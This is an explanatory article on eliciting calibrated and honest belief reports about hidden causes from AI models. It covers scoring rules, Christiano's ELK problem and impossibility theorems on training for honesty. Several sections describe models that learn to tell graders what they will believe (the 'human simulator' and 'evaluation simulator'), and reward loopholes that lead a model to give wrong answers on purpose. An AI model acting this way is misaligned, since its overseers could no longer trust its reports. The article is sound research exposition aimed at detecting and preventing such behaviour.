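# How AI models represent and report uncertainty about causes no one can observe

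## Hidden causes, posterior probabilities and belief reports

A hidden cause, which statisticians call a latent variable, is a feature of the world that affects the data someone collects but does not appear in them. Examples include a crack inside a machine, a customer's preferences and, before it was first observed in 1846, the planet Neptune. AI systems that learn by prediction may come to estimate such causes, because a system that has inferred that a machine is probably cracked will predict the machine's next readings better than one that has not. The people who run the machine would usually want to know the probability of a crack too, since an engineer acts differently at 5% than at 60%.

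Researchers disagree about how to get reliable probabilities for hidden causes from an AI model. Some think a model can learn to state well-founded probabilities, much as weather forecasters do. Others would write the hidden causes into the model as explicit statements. Still others would ignore what the model states and read its beliefs from its internal workings. Some also argue that feedback on a model's answers can never guarantee that the answers are honest. These positions all rest on a few ideas from probability theory, and one small example can introduce most of those ideas.

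### A pump with a hidden crack

Suppose one in ten pumps of a certain make has a crack in its casing that nobody can see. An engineer reads each pump's alarm once a day. Each day, the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the casing is cracked and 0.2 if it is intact. Given the state of the casing, readings on different days are independent.

The alarm sounds. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a crack after this evidence (the posterior) from the probability before it (the prior) and from how likely the alarm was in either case. The vertical bar means "given":

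P(crack | alarm) = P(alarm | crack) × P(crack) / P(alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

One alarm triples the probability of a crack, but the pump is still more likely to be intact, because intact pumps are so much more common that their false alarms outnumber the true ones. After a second alarm, the probability of a crack rises to 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.036) = 0.64. Out of 1,000 pumps, about 100 will trigger the alarm on both days, 64 with a crack and 36 without.

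The probability of a third alarm is the average of the alarm probabilities with and without a crack, weighted by how likely each case is: 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.584. It is quicker to work with the odds of a crack, which each alarm multiplies by four (0.8 divided by 0.2) and each silent day divides by four.

| Readings so far | Odds of a crack | Probability of a crack | Probability that the next reading is an alarm |
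|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| One alarm | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.385 |
| Two alarms | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.584 |
| One alarm, one silent day | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

An engineer can check the 0.584 probability of an alarm on the third day by taking many pumps that have already had two alarms and counting whether about 58% sound again. Alarm data alone can never check the 0.64 probability that the casing is cracked, however long the record grows, because it has no entry for the casing. An engineer who trusts the alarm rates of 0.8 for cracked pumps and 0.2 for intact ones can work back from 0.584 to 0.64, but somebody had to open some pumps to learn those rates. From the alarm record alone, a statistician could at best discover that the pumps fall into a small group that alarms often and a large group that alarms seldom, without learning which group has the cracks.

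### What prediction builds and what it leaves out

The description of the pump is a latent-variable model. It gives a probability for each state of the hidden variable and specifies how likely each observation is in each state. If z is the state of the casing and x is the readings, the model predicts the readings by summing over the hidden states, p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z). The hidden variable explains why readings on different days appear to depend on each other. Over all pumps, the chance of an alarm is 0.26, but it rises to 0.385 after one alarm. Among only the cracked pumps, or only the intact ones, this dependence disappears. Because a person explicitly included the crack as a variable, anyone can get its probability directly from the model.

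A neural network instead makes its predictions through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the predictions fit the data, and the weights then stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from each input. They change with the input and are not labeled with what they represent.

Training on alarms could still produce an activation that tracks the crack. The number of alarms minus the number of silent days captures everything in a pump's history that helps predict its future readings. A network that keeps this running total, or the posterior computed from it, can discard the rest of the history and still predict as well as the data allow. Training that penalises bad forecasts therefore favours an internal estimate of the crack but does not require one. For two or three readings, a network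 could memorise the right forecasts (0.26, 0.385, 0.584) without representing the 0.64 probability of a crack, but memorisation becomes less practical as histories get longer and more varied. Experiments can test whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, carry a probability distribution over hidden states, or "belief state".

Even if the network contains the estimate, its output is a forecast of the next reading. To output the sentence "the casing is cracked with probability 0.64", it would need further machinery that takes the internal number, connects it to the English word "crack" and writes it down. That machinery would not improve the alarm forecasts, so training on alarms does not build it.

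A belief report is the probability or answer that a model gives when asked about a hidden cause. An internal estimate is what a researcher can decode from the model's activations, whether or not the model outputs it. Researchers usually decode it with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, for example, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put questions to five small Qwen2.5 language models and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. They then fitted separate probes at up to 21 depths of each network.

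### Scoring a stated probability

If a model states probabilities, one way to test them is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which the model gives a probability of 70% should turn out true. Forecasters often fail this test. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecaster had put the probability at 0.8 or higher, it rained only about half the time.

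Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and his worry was that forecasters would choose their forecasts with an eye to the verification score instead of the weather. He proposed a score that leaves nothing to gain by this. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), a forecaster who states the probability q receives the penalty (q − y)². (Brier's original version adds up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figure, so that his scale runs from 0 to 2.) If the forecaster actually believes that the probability is p, the penalty to expect is

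p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q = p. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by stating their actual belief. For the third alarm, where p is 0.584, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.243, while one who rounds up to certainty expects 0.416. Some plausible scores reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, without the square, the honest forecaster would expect 0.486 and the one who rounds up would expect 0.416.

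A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their actual probability, and strictly proper if every other report makes their expected score worse. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards and write S(P, Q) for the expected reward of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. Strict propriety then means that S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only if P = Q. The Brier score with its sign reversed is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Language models are trained on this logarithmic score when they learn to predict the next piece of text.

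Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who states 0.1 for every pump is perfectly calibrated, since one pump in ten has a crack, but doesn't help an engineer decide which pumps to open. Another forecaster waits for two readings and states the posterior, which will be 0.64, 0.10 or 0.007. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has an expected Brier score of 0.056, compared with 0.090 for the first (lower is better). In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 on his scale, while the forecasts actually made scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of forecasts sharpness, and note that forecasts taken from long-run climate records are calibrated by construction but often lack it.

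A low calibration error can also mislead people who measure language models. On 842 questions for which they had all their measures, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the smaller calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but it had a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and only half the resolution, meaning the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. After the researchers rescaled it, it mostly stayed close to the overall share of correct answers, rather like the forecaster who says 0.1 for every pump. These are small models of an older generation and the figures may well not carry over to larger ones, but a low calibration error would be just as easy to misread there.

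A proper scoring rule also needs an outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when comparing its own problem, training AI systems to report beliefs honestly, with the older literature on scoring forecasters. For the pump, the y in (q − y)² is unknown until someone opens the casing, so until then the 0.64 can't be scored with this or any other proper scoring rule.

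### Hidden from whom, and for how long

Whether a fact is hidden depends on the party. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for a party if that party has immediate access to it when deciding what to do, and latent otherwise. They argue that the variables that matter when questioning a model are those latent for the questioner.

A cause can be hidden from the questioner but not from the model. Suppose the pump's controller receives images from an ultrasound sensor inside the casing and the engineer does not. The controller does not need to infer the cause from alarms, so the only uncertainty is whether it will report what the images show. The engineer could check the report by asking for the images.

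Sometimes the cause is hidden from both the model and the people overseeing it. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. Its developers see the same measurements, so both can only infer the sunshine from its effects. Even with the same data, one side may infer more than the other. In another example, a drone streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The shapes of the surrounding objects are hidden from both, but the operator cannot interpret the raw laser points, so the drone may estimate the shapes much better. When the cause is hidden, even an honest report, meaning one that matches what the model believes, can be false. If the model reports a crack in every pump with two alarms, it will be wrong about 36% of them.

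Some causes are hidden at first and observed later. By the 1840s astronomers knew that the observed positions of Uranus did not match the path predicted by Newton's laws. Possible explanations included errors of observation, a departure from Newton's law of gravity at great distances, and the pull of an unknown planet. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed there was a planet and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Anyone who had assigned a probability to the planet's existence could then have been scored on their accuracy.

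Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who had made similar calculations in England, both greatly overestimated Neptune's distance from the Sun. They had its direction nearly right but its orbit wrong, so they successfully predicted what a telescope would show while poorly estimating part of the hidden cause. The method did not always work. Percival Lowell later inferred another planet from apparent remaining discrepancies in the orbits. Pluto, which Clyde Tombaugh found in 1930, seemed to confirm his inference until the discovery of its moon in 1978 allowed astronomers to estimate its mass, which was far too small to have caused such discrepancies.

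Causes that are discovered later can supply the missing outcomes for training data, but these cases may not be typical. If engineers open only pumps that have sounded two alarms in two days, 64% of the opened pumps will have cracks. A model that states 0.64 for every pump will then look perfectly calibrated on the opened pumps, even though only 10% of all pumps have cracks.

### Belief about a cause and confidence in an answer

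The probability of a hidden cause differs from a model's confidence in its own answer, though the two are easy to confuse. After one alarm, the probability of a crack is 0.31. Asked whether the pump has a crack, a sensible model answers "no", and its confidence in that answer should be 0.69. One number determines the other only when there are two possibilities. Suppose the trouble might be a crack (0.40), a worn bearing (0.35) or a faulty sensor (0.25). A model that answers "a crack" with confidence 0.40 leaves out how the remaining 0.60 divides between the other causes, which an engineer ordering spare parts would want to know. If the model gives only its best answer, which is all that Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty requires, it leaves out the 0.40 as well.

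A model's confidence in an answer can also come from its past accuracy on similar questions. If it has learned that it gets about 70% of a certain type of question right, it can state 0.7 every time and be calibrated without weighing the possible answers to any particular question.

Many experiments measure confidence of this second sort. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers show a model a multiple-choice question and its earlier answer, then ask it to rate the chance that the answer is correct on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Ghosh and colleagues also asked about the correctness of answers, using trivia and mathematics questions whose solutions the graders already had. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another. Neither study involves a cause hidden from the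 questioner. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether such confidence reflects a computed probability of being correct or only the strength of the raw evidence. It also distinguishes the confidence carried by the model's scores for the possible answers from the confidence the model states in words.

Asking a model about the event itself is closer to the case of the pump. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks models for the probability that an event occurs, then compares the answer with a belief inferred statistically from a large number of the same model's other responses. The single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, and much less for weak models. This is encouraging for asking models directly, but the method only compares one of a model's outputs with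 many others. It would not detect a case where all of them differ in the same way from what the network's activations encode.

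## The view that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honest reports

Training a network on alarms does not push it to develop a way of putting its estimate of a crack into words. Developers could train it further by asking it about the crack and rewarding answers that graders mark as good. But graders can only judge answers by what they can find out, so the network may learn to give answers that earn good grades instead of answers that match its own estimate. Some researchers argue that feedback on answers can never rule this out, however careful the graders are. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, made this argument informally in 2020, and a formal version followed in June 2026.

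### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. The model may predict well because it contains a detailed representation of her thoughts, but that does not enable it to answer "What is Alice thinking?" The trainers also could not check its answer if it gave one.

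He calls a fact accessible if trainers can get it out of a model by direct checking or by transfer. In direct checking, they test the claim themselves, using other accessible facts if needed, and a single test at any time during training is enough. Transfer is possible because the simplest model that reports one thing correctly may also correctly report something else that nobody trained it on. For example, a model that forecasts the next minute, hour and day by simulating the physics may also forecast the next year, because the same simulation can run for longer. Accessible information is the smallest set of facts closed under these two mechanisms, and everything outside that set is inaccessible. The set starts with what people can check and grows as transfer adds facts and people use those facts to check more, until there is nothing new to add.

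In one of Christiano's examples, which resembles the pump, whether a machine will break tomorrow is accessible, but damage to a hard-to-observe component may not be. He also contrasts the figures on a financial statement with the money a person really has. He was unsure how to classify some facts. Long-range forecasts, for example, can become accessible only by transfer, and he did not know whether transfer would work for them.

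Christiano thinks transfer probably doesn't cover Alice's thoughts, even though predicting her words and describing her thoughts take almost the same work. His reason is that a description needs a "last mile" of extra machinery, absent from the simplest predictor, to turn the internal representation into statements a person can understand. The last mile for the pump is a short formula that converts the number of alarms minus the number of silent days into a probability, but for a network's representation of a human mind it could be very long.

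Trainers could do without inaccessible facts, but Christiano expects this to have serious drawbacks. He compares it to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured outcomes. The company would erode whatever it failed to measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality.

### A policy that aims at the grade

Christiano calls the model that reports only accessible facts M, and the model that adds the last mile M\*. M\* is more complex than M, so trainers who want M\* need an objective that penalizes M. They can easily create one by rewarding correct answers to questions they can check, and plausible, consistent answers to questions they can't. M fails on the questions they can't check because it does not produce coherent accounts of Alice's thoughts.

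But the same objective also rewards another model, which Christiano calls BAD. For every question, BAD gives the answer that will minimize the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If someone asks whether Alice is happy, BAD in effect answers a different question, which is what reply that person would find most believable. M already contains what is needed to answer this substitute question, which is accessible because trainers can observe their own reactions. BAD may therefore be much simpler than M\*, since it only has to add the substitution, while M\* has to add machinery for explaining inaccessible facts.

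BAD's loss is also hard to beat. It answers checkable questions correctly, because correct answers have the lowest loss. On uncheckable questions, it gives the answer graders like best, which scores at least as well as the truth, and better whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to them. A weak model might misjudge what graders like and so have a higher loss than M\*. Christiano expected this problem to disappear by the time models understand the world and their own training about as well as people do.

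Christiano considered several responses and doubted them all. One relies on continuity. Saying something because one believes it differs sharply from saying it to earn a reward, and if weak models start out doing the first, trainers might keep them doing it. He found such schemes brittle and thought people tended to be optimistic about them before anyone could test them. He was a bit more hopeful about a variant that relies on continuity in how models behave and uses each version of a model to help check its successor.

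Another response is to favor models that use less computation. BAD works out what is true and then what to say, so a model that simply reported the truth would save a step. But BAD may still have the shorter description, and a preference for simple models is an important part of why machine learning works. Christiano doubted that trainers could replace that preference with one for less computation and still get competitive models.

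A third possibility was to check consistency by rewarding two models that cannot communicate for giving the same account, in the hope that the truth is the easiest account to agree on. He thought this was unlikely to work. Two models that both understand the graders could also agree on what the graders would believe. He was also sceptical of keeping models ignorant of how their training works, since that protection would weaken as models improved. Still, he described his argument as informal and saw a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would allow a solution.

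### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made the problem more concrete by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera will show if the plan is carried out. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, may look just as good as a plan that protects the diamond. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

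A second output, the reporter, is meant to draw out what the predictor knows by reading its internal state and answering questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

What the reporter learns depends on how its answers relate to the predictor's internal state. The authors study a simplified case in which the predictor and the people each use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, from which one can calculate probabilities. The people's network has a variable for the location of the diamond, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter could then be either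 of the following:

- The **direct translator** calculates the people's variables from the predictor's. It looks through the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the people's categories its position falls under.
- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them and reports that.

The two agree on every scene that people understand. If the robbers have tampered with the camera in a way nobody can detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The training scenes are all ones that people understand, so the two reporters have exactly the same training loss, and the data cannot determine which of them training will produce. If people make systematic mistakes in their labels, the human simulator copies those mistakes and gets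 the lower loss. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later call for solutions, warns that a search for any mapping between the two networks may therefore end in the human simulator. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

Christiano and his co-authors test possible solutions in a game where a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would fail. A single possible situation, however unlikely, defeats the strategy. They chose this standard because they wanted a method that would keep working for systems far more capable than those they could experiment on.

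Several of the builder's proposals improve the training data, but in the examples here, that rules out one human simulator and leaves another that is better informed. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who watch the footage, and then label the scene using what they know they did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three will usually miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will get many of these scenes wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get them right but still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but the breaker can answer that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow.

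The builder can also penalize reporters for how they reach their answers. A penalty on complexity seems promising, because the human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions get longer as the predictor gets larger and its variables become less like everyday objects. The human simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it will be the simpler of the two when the predictor is large enough.

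Penalizing computation time works somewhat better. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is going on, while the human simulator has to infer what a person would think. The breaker replies that inferring what a person would think may be easy on the training scenes, which would leave the direct translator with little advantage. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training scenes would make direct translation the fastest way to answer.

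Comparing answers across scenes might also expose a human simulator. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report it only there. The breaker responds with a reporter that selects answers to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. *ELK prize results*, which discusses proposed solutions to the problem, describes the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. A reporter can defeat this by randomizing its answers.

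None of this persuaded the authors that the problem was insoluble. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues (2026) use theorems in place of the game. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. In these diagrams, arrows connect three types of variable. Chance variables are facts about the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables give its reward. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing based on that information.

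In one example, an agent judges whether code is correct. The variable Y is whether the code really is correct. The agent reads the code and gives an answer, D. A human engineer, the evaluator, reaches a verdict, E. The reward U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Y has no arrow to U, so the truth affects the reward only through the engineer's verdict.

The diagrams also cover changes in circumstances, such as a switch from ordinary code to code written by someone who hides bugs on purpose. Such a change gives some variables a new probability distribution. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them, a standard no real system meets exactly.

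An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use a second diagram that represents the agent's beliefs. An answer y is honest if no other value is more probable according to those beliefs:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every possible value ŷ.

Someone who honestly reports what they believe can still give a false answer, either because they lack information or because they have a bad model of the situation. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time may lack the information to spot a wrong call, and repeat it. Another referee's linesmen are always right, but the referee has a bad model of the situation, wrongly believing that someone has bribed them, and overrules a correct call.

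Under Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful policies are the same if the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations put it "in a position to correctly guess" Y. The proof uses an earlier result by two of the paper's authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of that environment. If the agent's expected reward is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to δ. When the observations determine the value of Y, an accurate model gives that value a probability of 1. If δ is small enough, the agent gives it a probability of more than 1/2, which makes it the agent's best guess.

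The first condition is much stronger than it sounds, because Friedl and colleagues prove that being in a position to guess correctly is equivalent to having observations that leave only one possible value of Y. After two alarms the probability of a crack is 0.64, so Theorem 4.1 does not apply to the pump, or to any other hidden cause that the evidence leaves in doubt. A more modest point in the appendix does apply. If the reward depends on the truth, the agent maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess. For example, an agent that earns a reward for every correct answer about an opened pump should answer "cracked" after two alarms, because it will be right 64% of the time. Accurate feedback, where it exists, can therefore reward honesty about uncertain causes.

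### What happens when the evaluator errs

Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the engineer tends to overlook a certain timing bug and passes 80% of the code that contains it. An agent that spots the bug and answers "incorrect" will match the verdict 20% of the time, while an agent that answers "correct" will match it 80% of the time. The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct. (This is the human simulator under a broader name, since the evaluator need not be a person.)

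Random mistakes need not cause this problem. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of the code, the true answer still matches the verdict more often than the false one does. Random mistakes can therefore leave the best guess unchanged, but they change the probability an agent should state to get the best score.

Theorem 5.2 applies even when the engineer labels every training example correctly, provided the engineer would be wrong about some other code, such as code with bugs too subtle for a human to find. The proof compares an agent whose goal is to say whether the code is correct with one whose goal is to say what the engineer will decide. On the training distributions, exactly the same policies achieve both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal with complete competence everywhere therefore earns the maximum reward in training and counts as robustly capable there. A training strategy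 that might output any robustly capable agent might output this one, which will say that code with those subtle bugs is correct.

The argument for this view is based on a more general lemma about goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. The lemma applies to any training environment that is consistent with two goals that lead to different behavior elsewhere.

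### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 applies to training strategies that are "indifferent between robustly capable agents". According to the appendix, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either of them. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because the evaluation simulator has a perfect training record and the strategy may output any agent with such a record. The theorem thus shows that flawless feedback does not rule out the evaluation simulator.

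The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy that uses feedback only on behavior can still favor some agents over others. Two networks that give identical answers in training may differ in their complexity, in how much they compute and in how far their weights have moved from where they started, and a training algorithm can favor one over the other on any of these grounds. If it reliably favored honest networks, it would not be indifferent, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply. However, the words "for all the developers know" put the burden of proof on the developers, so a tendency to favor honest networks gives no guarantee unless someone has demonstrated it.

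The theorem also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent. It would hold if one training run in a million produced an evaluation simulator, or if nearly all of them did. It would also hold no matter how often the evaluator went wrong outside training, as long as it did so on a single distribution. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but someone deciding how far to trust a particular model most needs to know these frequencies, which only experiments can supply.

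Theorem 5.1 has the stronger conclusion that dishonesty is inevitable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is optimal. Christiano and colleagues also worry about systematic mistakes in the labels, yet they expect some room for error. They argue that if a training method favors the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, it should still do so when mistakes are rare enough. A method that needs only 10,000 examples to learn the honest reporter could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The conclusions differ because a real training run need not capture the small extra reward from copying rare mistakes, whereas a robustly capable agent does so by definition.

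Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so that each question refers clearly to something in the agent's model. They leave aside ontology mismatch, where a question may not refer clearly to anything in that model.

### Best guesses and probabilities

An honest answer gives only the most probable value, so an agent that considers a crack 51% likely and one that considers it 99% likely would both answer "cracked".

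In their appendix, Friedl and colleagues list several ways to understand a question about an uncertain variable, including as a request for the agent's probabilities, and say that each would need its own definition of honesty. They chose to treat the question as a request for the agent's best guess because they found this conceptually clearer and because language models usually make plain assertions in conversation. They add that a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest about a forecast that someone will score, whereas developers want an AI system to stay honest in use, when no one scores its answers.

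The paper does not prove its impossibility result for agents that report probabilities, but its construction seems to extend easily to them. Suppose an agent states the probability that a pump's casing is cracked, and trainers apply the Brier score using the verdict of an inspector who opens each pump. In training, the inspector is always right, so for every pump the probability of a crack equals the probability that the inspector will report one. Agents that report either probability therefore get the same expected score.

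Now suppose the agent moves on to a new make of pump with finer cracks. The inspector finds only half of them and never reports a crack that isn't there. If the evidence makes a crack 64% likely, an honest agent will state 0.64, while an agent that predicts the inspector's verdict will state 0.32. Judged by the inspector's records, the second agent will look perfectly calibrated and the honest one will look overconfident. This happens because a proper scoring rule rewards an accurate probability for the event it scores, which here is the inspector's verdict.

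Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to obtain probabilities without asking the reporter to state them. In one version of their set-up, the predictor represents its uncertainty by drawing samples, each describing one way the world might be. The reporter answers questions about the world in a given sample, and people can estimate a probability by drawing many samples and counting the answers. For a pump with two alarms, a direct translator would report a crack in about 64 samples out of 100.

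This makes answers easier to grade. If the diamond stays in the room, people can't easily say that a reporter was wrong to give this a probability of 10%, but they can say that "no" is the wrong answer for a sample in which it stays. However, training could still produce either of the two reporters. If all 100 samples contain the same alarm readings, a human simulator that relies on those readings can't tell the cracked pumps from the intact ones, so it will give whatever answer the engineer would give, perhaps "cracked" 100 times.

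### Ways around the result

Developers can try to extend what the evaluator can check. Theorem 5.2 requires a distribution on which the evaluator errs, and every pump that someone opens, or bug that eventually crashes a program, provides a label that does not depend on the engineer's guess. These labels can narrow the gap, but they can't close it for causes that will never be observable. A human simulator can imitate a better-informed observer, so the problem returns wherever answers can't be checked.

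Training could also use information about the network's internal workings, a possibility Christiano raised in 2020. Even a crude understanding of how a model chooses its answers might distinguish a model that reports its estimate from one that predicts its grade. Friedl and colleagues likewise suggest using interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a network, to provide feedback during training. This feedback does not depend only on behavior, but a version of Theorem 5.1 still applies to it. If a probe determines which answers earn a reward, the probe is the evaluator, and an agent that can predict the probe's mistakes does best by agreeing with them.

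Finally, the training process may favor honest agents. The penalty on computation time is one attempt to make it do so, and ordinary training might favor them without any penalty. Experimenters can check for this by training a model on questions that a deliberately limited evaluator gets right, then testing it on questions that this evaluator would get wrong but the experimenters can answer. Friedl and colleagues call for studies of this sort, including work on how honesty generalizes from easy questions to hard ones. The experiments would measure how often evaluation simulators appear, at least for causes hidden from the limited evaluator. Applying the result to causes hidden from everyone would require assuming that models treat the two kinds of question alike.

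## The view that models can be trained to state calibrated probabilities

The impossibility theorems don't establish how often training produces a dishonest model, and a more hopeful view is that it need not happen often. On this view, developers should ask a model for probabilities on questions whose answers they can check, use a proper scoring rule to reward it, and rely on the skill carrying over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

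The case for this rests on the similarity between the two kinds of question. If the questions come from many fields and vary in difficulty, a model can't score well by stating its usual accuracy every time. It has to weigh the evidence for each answer and turn the result into a number, as it must when someone asks about the crack in a pump. A language model has less of Christiano's "last mile" to cover than a network trained only on alarms, because it has already learned from text what a crack is and how people express doubt. When graders use a reliable answer key, a model doesn't score better by telling them what they would like to believe.

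An evaluation simulator would earn the same reward in training, so the view rests on an uncertain assumption about the kind of model that training tends to produce. Researchers can test part of this assumption by training a model on one kind of question and measuring its calibration on another.

### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from 2022. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether an answer was true or false and took the probability they gave to the word "true" as their confidence.

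Since then, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong guess. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which models became overconfident after such training.

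Their alternative requires the model to reason, give an answer, analyze its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

This seems to leave a loophole, since a model could avoid the penalty altogether by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. The expected reward shows why that doesn't pay. For an answer that has probability p of being correct, it is

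p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². In the faulty pump example, the possible causes are a crack (0.40), a worn bearing (0.35) and a faulty sensor (0.25). Answering "a crack" with confidence 0.40 gives an expected reward of 0.16, "a worn bearing" with confidence 0.35 gives about 0.12, and an absurd answer with confidence 0 gives zero.

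Rewarding only calibration would bring the loophole back. With the Brier penalty alone, "a crack" has an expected reward of −0.24, below the zero an absurd answer gets. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this sort may teach models to give wrong answers on purpose. The loophole also returns if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. With natural logarithms, "a crack" then has an expected reward of about −0.27, and an absurd answer earns a higher reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two scores to their limits: the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

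### Calibration inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. They tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

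To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The table compares their method with the usual reward alone and with the usual reward plus a second model trained only to judge the first model's answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
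|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

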